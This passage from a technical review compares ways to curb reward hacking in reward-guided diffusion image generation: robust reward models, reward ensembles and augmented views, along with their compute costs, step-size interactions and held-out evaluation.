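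where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the reward. The method therefore raises the reward minus a penalty on its steepness, which favors images around which the score changes slowly. Random noise rarely moves an image far along its steepest direction, whereas this method goes straight there. For a linear reward, however, $H$ is zero and the gradient stays the same, so the method has the same gap as averaging over noise.

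Before each update, RSA-FT also shifts the diffusion model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward and computes the gradient at the shifted weights. Kim and Sim set both distances to 0.01. If spread evenly over the image, that changes each input by less than a hundredth of a brightness level, so the "worse" image looks identical to the original.

To justify penalizing steepness, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and measured sharpness, meaning how far the reward fell after the short move. During training, held-out scores tended to be lower when sharpness was higher, with correlations of −0.802 for PickScore and −0.669 for ImageReward. But sharpness and reward hacking may both grow as training continues, so the correlations don't show that one causes the other. They also rely on two reward models as substitutes for human preference, and PickScore shares its CLIP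 backbone with HPSv2.

The ablations are more informative because they change the method itself. Kim and Sim added each part to four ways of fine-tuning on HPSv2. Besides DRaFT and ReFL, they used AlignProp, which passes the gradient back through a random number of final denoising steps, and DRTune, which uses a tenth of the steps, spread over the run. These are the resulting ImageReward scores, which serve as a held-out reward:

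| Fine-tuning method | Plain | Image shifted | Weights shifted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT (last step) | 0.126 | 0.182 | 0.157 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 0.032 | 0.453 | 0.511 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.882 | 0.932 |
| DRTune | 0.842 | 0.878 | 0.853 | 0.903 |

Each part improved this measure, and using both improved it most. HPSv2.1, which is close to the training reward, also rose in all four full versions, so the method doesn't work merely by slowing optimization. The paper's claim that each part improves every score is wrong for DRTune, where either part alone lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83 and shifting only the weights also lowered HPSv2.1.

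Some scores also differ between the paper's tables. For DRTune with the full method, the main results list an ImageReward score of 1.452, but the ablation and the running text both give 0.903, so the higher figure is probably a mistake. ReFL with the full method has 0.903 in one table and 0.932 in the other, and the starting scores for AlignProp differ slightly too. These discrepancies don't reverse any result, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences in scores.

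RSA-FT, which flattens each reward, also gave small gains when combined with a reward ensemble. When DRTune optimized HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic score together, adding RSA-FT raised ImageReward from 1.192 to 1.268.

A study with 17 raters supports the method, but Kim and Sim acknowledge that the study is too small for firm conclusions. They did not test Gaussian averaging, so we don't know whether the worst nearby image is a better choice than a set of random noisy views. All of these results come from fine-tuning. In guidance, the same two gradients could be computed on the clean-image estimate, but the optimization is much shorter, so there might be less to correct.

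### What robust training costs, and which errors it leaves

Kim and Sim consider a robust reward model impractical because it would need a more expressive network and a lot of labeled data. This is a fair concern for a model trained on human preferences from scratch, because reward models already need large preference datasets and a seven-step attack adds as many as seven gradient computations to every training update.

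FARE weakens the objection because it needs images but no labels, and two epochs were enough to make CLIP robust. Since PickScore works like CLIP, one could apply FARE to its image encoder and keep its text encoder. Croce and colleagues did not try this, and doing so may not preserve the fine distinctions PickScore learned from preferences.

Their results for one CLIP architecture show why that is a concern. All figures are percentages:

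| Test | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 71.8 | 62.6 | 67.1 |
| Average of 13 other classification datasets | 71.6 | 60.2 | 56.2 |
| The same 13 datasets under attack (up to 4 brightness levels) | 0.0 | 28.4 | 31.8 |
| Choosing the more similar of two images, as people do | 87.2 | 90.6 | 92.3 |

Robust training made CLIP clearly worse at matching images to class names but better at judging which images look alike. A reward model for text-to-image generation has to match a picture to a prompt and also judge how it looks, so robust training could make it better or worse overall. PickScore's accuracy is modest to begin with, so it has little to lose. Random views also change what a reward model responds to, but one can adjust or drop them for a particular prompt, whereas any accuracy lost in robust training is lost for every prompt.

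Adversarial training also prepares a model only for changes up to a chosen size, and the accuracy of the robust CLIP models fell to zero once the changes were large enough. A guided run can move an image much farther than 4 brightness levels. Robust training may still be useful over that distance, because it shapes the gradient at every step, and the reconstructions from gray images covered a long distance too.

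Adversarial training cannot correct a reward model's wrong preferences, however. If a model scores oversaturated pictures too highly, a robust version of it probably will too. The robust version might even push toward them more effectively, since its gradient no longer goes into invisible patterns. Structural artifacts that most reward models miss, such as extra limbs, would also remain, because they are not small changes in pixel values. To correct such errors, a robust model needs a second model that scores images differently, just as an ordinary one does.

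A defense can also use robust and ordinary models together. Croce and colleagues combined an ordinary detector of unsafe images with one based on robust CLIP and flagged an image if either detector did. Under attack, the ordinary detector caught 28.2 percent of unsafe images, the robust one 82.8 percent and the combination 91.0 percent. But the combination correctly classified only 89.6 percent of unaltered safe images, compared with 98.2 percent for the ordinary detector. Guidance could similarly use the lower of two normalized rewards, one of them robust, so that an adversarial pattern would have to raise the robust score too.

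### The missing comparison

None of these papers compares random views, a reward ensemble and a robust reward model in diffusion guidance. Kawar and colleagues tested a robust classifier in diffusion guidance, but neither random views nor an ensemble. Croce and colleagues compared robust training against random views, but without a diffusion model. Kim and Sim changed the generator's weights.

A direct test could start with PickScore and a robust copy of it. It would first check how well both predict ordinary human preferences, so that a loss of accuracy isn't mistaken for a failure of robust gradients. The same text-to-image model would then generate images from the same prompts and starting noise under six conditions: no guidance, plain PickScore, PickScore with 16 views, PickScore averaged with ImageReward, robust PickScore, and robust PickScore with 16 views.

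The test would need to run each condition at several guidance scales. Kawar and colleagues found that the best scale for their robust classifier was twice the best scale for the ordinary one, so a single shared scale could favor one method by accident. The test should also include scales well above the best one, where reward hacking is more likely to appear. The images would need scores from a held-out reward and ratings from people, ideally with separate questions about noise, match with the prompt, and overall quality.

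If PickScore with views matched the robust copy in such a test, there would be little reason to retrain reward models for guidance. I think they are fairly likely to match on fine noise, because guided runs are short and the diffusion model removes some of the noise itself. The robust copy might do better on prompts that depend on color, position or the number of objects, because it can score the whole picture without the random changes that hide those properties.

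## What do the defenses cost, and what else must be set with them?

A guided step with $N$ views and $M$ reward models needs $N \times M$ reward evaluations, each with a forward pass for the score and a backward pass for its gradient. With 16 views, 4 models and 50 guided steps, an image takes 16 × 4 × 50 = 3,200 evaluations, compared with 50 for plain guidance. The decoder and the diffusion network still need only one backward pass per step.

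That one backward pass takes a lot of compute. In *RadAG*, Jeon and Kim (2026) timed guidance on FLUX.2-klein, a four-step generator. Their method works out how the attention in one late block of the network would have to change to lower the reward, then steers the sample the opposite way, so the gradient has to travel through only the last few blocks. This made the generator's backward pass more than six times faster and the whole run 30 to 40 percent shorter than with DPS, a standard form of guidance. These figures imply that the generator's backward pass takes roughly 40 to 50 percent of a DPS run. A second view would therefore add much less time than a second run, but 64 evaluations per step would probably take longer than everything else.

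### Trading time against memory and noise

Scoring all the views in one batch is fastest, but the program has to keep the intermediate results of every forward pass until the backward pass is over. If they don't fit in memory, there are several ways to save:

- **Accumulating gradients.** The program scores a few views at a time, adds their gradients at the clean-image estimate and frees the memory. It then sends the total through the decoder and the diffusion network once. The result is the same as with one large batch, but the small batches take longer.
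- **Using one model per step.** Choosing one of the four models at random cuts the 3,200 evaluations to 800. On average, the gradient points the same way as the ensemble's, but each step is noisier. Letting the models take turns gives each of them 12 or 13 of the 50 steps. Whichever model comes last still acts alone on the final details. Rules based on disagreement don't allow this shortcut, because they compare all the scores at the same step. The minimum rule needs every model's forward pass, but only one backward pass.
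- **Gradient checkpointing.** The program stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest. Wallace and colleagues point out that the running time grows in proportion to the memory saved. Dandapanthula and Boffi needed checkpointing to fit guidance for FLUX.1, which has 12 billion parameters, on a 48 GB graphics card.

Eyring and colleagues measured the cost of an ensemble in noise optimization, with one view and 50 rounds per image:

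| Method | Time per round | Time per image | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOODL with CLIP | 24 s | 20 min | 40 GB |
| ReNO on SD-Turbo with CLIP | 0.2 s | 10 s | 10 GB |
| ReNO on SD-Turbo with four reward models | 0.4 s | 20 s | 15 GB |

Going from one reward model to four doubled the time and raised memory use by 50%. The three extra models added 0.2 seconds per round, or about 0.07 seconds each. At that rate, 3,200 evaluations would take about three and a half minutes. Batching would probably shorten this a good deal, since a large graphics card can score 16 small images in much less than 16 times the time it takes to score one.

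### When the cheap defense stops being cheap

A robust reward model needs extra computation only during training, unlike augmented views and ensembles, which need it for every image. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) lists a running time about 2.1 times that of ordinary training for "free" adversarial training, which uses each backward pass both to strengthen the attack and to update the weights. That figure is for image classifiers, and training against attacks that take several separate steps takes longer.

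By a rough count of forward and backward passes, training a robust model of the same size would take less compute than using 16 views per step after about 37,500 generated images. The two ImageNet epochs that Croce and colleagues used to make CLIP robust cover about 2.6 million training images. Assuming ten attack steps and one weight update per image, training needs about 28 million passes. In a run of 50 steps, using 16 views instead of one adds 750 passes per generated image.

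Someone making a few hundred pictures is much better off with views than with a robust copy, but for a service that generates millions, views take more compute. This calculation assumes that the robust copy is as accurate as the original and works without views, and there is little evidence for either. It also leaves out the work of training and checking the robust copy.

### How many views are enough?

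The random error from using few views matters less over a whole run than in a single step. Let $g$ be the gradient of the view-averaged reward, and suppose the gradient from a single view contains a random error four times as long as $g$. (The ratio is illustrative.) With $N$ independent views, the error is $4/\sqrt{N}$ times as long as $g$. Over $T$ steps, the useful parts add up to $T g$, while independent errors partly cancel and grow only with $\sqrt{T}$. The relative error after $T$ steps is therefore

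$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{N\,T}}.$$

This holds only if the sampler draws fresh views at each step. If it reuses the same ones, the error points the same way every time and never averages out:

| Views per step | Relative error after 1 step | After 50 steps with fresh views | After 50 steps with the same views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.57 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.28 | 2 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.14 | 1 |

The figures in the third column are optimistic because they treat $g$ as constant. In a real run, the gradient changes as the image takes shape, and few steps remain to average out errors made near the end. Still, a few views per step are probably enough for a long run. A four-step generator would need 12 or 13 views per step to match the total from a 50-step run with one view per step.

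The type of augmentation also matters. Shen and colleagues argue that noise alone would require too many copies to be practical, because the noise spreads over so many pixel dimensions. They instead used ten transformations chosen from shifts, resizing, color changes and cutout. With these, the ordinary ResNet-50 from their test without a diffusion model did produce the target's color and shape.

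They also tested the views in guidance itself, using CLIP to steer an ImageNet diffusion model toward text prompts. The CLIP score, measured with a larger CLIP model, was 27.7, compared with 25.9 for FreeDoM, the guidance method they built on. They report that FreeDoM sometimes produced badly shaped objects and credit the views with correcting this. However, they also changed the step-size rule, so the higher score doesn't show how much the views contributed.

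### Why a larger guidance scale can undo the protection

Both defenses make adversarial patterns pay less, but neither makes them worthless. Let $s$ be the total distance that guidance has pushed the image, which is roughly the guidance scale times the number of guided steps. Suppose real improvements raise the reward by $A(1-e^{-s/L})$, which levels off because a picture can match its prompt only so well. Suppose patterns raise it by $bs$, with no limit. From the point

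$$s^* = L\,\ln\frac{A}{bL}$$

onward, each further push gains more from patterns than from real improvements. A defense that cuts $b$ to a seventh moves this point by $L \ln 7$, or about $1.9L$. If $s^*$ was $2L$ before, it is now $3.9L$, and doubling the guidance scale uses up the whole margin. So does doubling the number of guided steps. Real images won't follow these curves exactly, but any defense that only weakens patterns has a similar limit as long as real improvements run out first.

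A run can have more guided updates than sampling steps. FreeDoM, for example, repeatedly adds noise back to the image and guides the same step again. In the CLIP test, it did this ten times for each step in the middle half of a 100-step run, for a total of roughly 550 guided updates.

Rules that adjust the step size automatically can also work against the defenses. Dandapanthula and Boffi rescale the guidance gradient to length 1 for stability. Under the error ratio assumed above, the useful part of the rescaled gradient would have length 0.24 with one view and 0.71 with 16, so going from one view to 16 would almost triple the effective guidance scale. Anyone who changes the number of views under such a rule has to set the scale again.

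Shen and colleagues use the Polyak step size, which multiplies the gradient $g_t$ by $\eta\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta\rVert/\lVert g_t\rVert^2$. The step then has length $\eta\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta\rVert/\lVert g_t\rVert$, so a shorter gradient gives a longer step. This helped guidance reach targets far from what the diffusion model normally produces, such as faces turned to the left when most faced right. But if gradients from different augmented views or reward models partly cancel, leaving $g_t$ half as long, the step becomes twice as long.

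*Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite. According to this paper, a small gradient means little is left to gain, and pushing hard can be counterproductive once sampling has moved far from the original model. Its method pulls each optimized noise prediction back toward the original one. The paper's advice seems better for an ensemble, where a small gradient often means that the models disagree.

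Stopping early saves time as well. In noise optimization, Eyring and colleagues found that ReNO still clearly beat SDXL when limited to the seven seconds SDXL takes, enough for about 17 of ReNO's usual 50 rounds. Guidance can also be limited to part of the run. Dandapanthula and Boffi guided only 5 of 28 steps.

### Over-optimization that comes from the guidance estimate

A June 2026 analysis attributes some over-optimization to the way practical methods estimate the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ over the possible final images from one or a few guesses. This cause would remain even with a perfect reward model.

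One dimension is enough to show the mechanism. Given the current noisy image, let the final value $X$ be normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $v$, and let the reward be $-(X-a)^2$ for a target $a$. Exact guidance follows the gradient of

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda (X-a)^2}\big] = -\frac{\lambda\,(m-a)^2}{1+2\lambda v} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+2\lambda v),$$

which is $-2\lambda(m-a)/(1+2\lambda v)$. With a single guess, the average gradient is $-2\lambda(m-a)$, which is too strong by a factor of $1+2\lambda v$. The reason is that $X$ may still land near the target by chance. These lucky outcomes dominate the exact average, so a gentle push is enough. A single guess leaves them out and pushes as if the outcome were already fixed.

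The remedy that Dandapanthula and Boffi propose is to divide the reward strength by this factor. Let $\tau$ run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the unguided images. The damped schedule is

$$\lambda_\tau = \frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda v_\tau}, \qquad v_\tau = \frac{\sigma^2(1-\tau)^2}{(1-\tau)^2+\tau^2\sigma^2}.$$

For $\lambda = \sigma = 1$, undamped guidance is three times too strong at the start, twice too strong at $\tau = 0.5$ and correct at the end. A lower constant scale can't fix this, because the size of the error changes during the run.

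The formula is exact for a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in all directions. Real images have no single $\sigma$, so the user must choose one. For most FLUX.1 pictures, Dandapanthula and Boffi used $\lambda = 100$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. The damped strength then starts at 33 and stays below 40 until $\tau$ is about 0.85, so for most of the run it hardly differs from a lower constant scale. Damped guidance kept the artist in the blue picture, the archaeologist's brush and the miner's split scene, but these comparisons used four images per setting, judged by eye.

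They also measured one case. The prompt asked for a diner with a neon sign, and the reward was the probability, according to a vision-language model, that the sign clearly showed the word "ECLIPSE". Each method generated 20 images:

| Method | Average score | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 | 7–15 s |
| One guess | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 | 11–23 s |
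| Eight guesses | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 | 37–76 s |
| One guess, damped | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 | about 11–23 s |

Ordinary guidance lowered the score it was meant to raise. Damping fixed this without extra compute, though it beat no guidance only by an amount within the margin of error. The best of four unguided images scored higher than the average image from any guided method, and generating all four took less time than generating one image with eight guesses.

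Adding more views or reward models doesn't correct this error, because they change only $r$ and the error would occur with any $r$. Noisy views are all copies of one estimate rather than separate guesses at the final image. An earlier method, LGD-MC, used noisy copies in place of the possible final images. Shen and colleagues object that random noise in so many dimensions puts nearly all the copies in a thin shell around the estimate, where there are probably no real images. LGD-MC had the lowest CLIP score of the five methods they compared, at 24.3.

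### Checking the settings with a held-out reward

Since the best scale depends on the views, the models, the step-size rule and the generator, it has to come from a test. A workable one looks like this:

1. Take about 100 prompts, fix the starting noise for each, and generate the images without guidance.
2. Generate them again with a low guidance scale, then double the scale in each further round. Change nothing else.
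3. In each round, score the finished images without augmentation. Record each steering model separately, along with a held-out reward that has a different backbone.
4. Show people each guided image next to the unguided one at full size, without saying which is which. Ask separately about visible defects, match with the prompt and overall quality.
5. Choose the highest scale before the held-out reward or the human ratings stop improving, even if the steering reward is still rising.

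The choice of held-out reward matters because HPSv2 has the same backbone as PickScore, while ImageReward has a different one. Shen and colleagues steered with one CLIP model and scored with a larger one to avoid rewarding adversarial images. Wallace and colleagues used CLIP models from two developers and acknowledged that the models' training data overlapped, but they also had people judge the images.

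Results from Jeon and Kim show what such a check can reveal. They steered FLUX.2-klein-4B with the LAION aesthetic score and averaged the results over 5,000 captions:

| Guidance | Aesthetic score (steering) | ImageReward | Q-Align | NIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.292 | 1.071 | 2.871 | 5.125 |
| DPS | 5.335 | 1.073 | 2.881 | 5.132 |
| FreeDoM | 6.149 | 1.026 | 3.132 | 5.408 |
| NoiseTilt | 6.376 | 1.095 | 3.061 | 5.312 |
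| RadAG | 6.521 | 1.107 | 3.110 | 5.328 |

With FreeDoM, ImageReward fell while Q-Align and NIMA rose. Those two rate image quality without using the prompt, so the images may have become more attractive but less faithful to it. Checking only Q-Align and NIMA would have missed this. NoiseTilt and RadAG reached higher aesthetic scores and also raised ImageReward, so a high steering reward is not in itself a sign of reward hacking.

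The steering reward is also a poor way to choose between methods. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (Guimarães and Perona, 2026) compared gradient-free ways of searching for good starting noise. On SDXL, DSearch reached the highest HPS score, 0.311, but scored only 0.580 on GenEval. Keeping the best of four images gave a lower HPS score, 0.298, but a higher GenEval score, 0.617. When the search used ImageReward, raising an already high reward also brought little improvement on GenEval.

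In a human comparison of 50 pairs, chance alone can easily produce a preference of up to 64 percent for one side. With 200 pairs, the limit is about 57 percent. A small comparison can therefore reveal gross defects at a high guidance scale, but not whether 16 views look slightly better than four.
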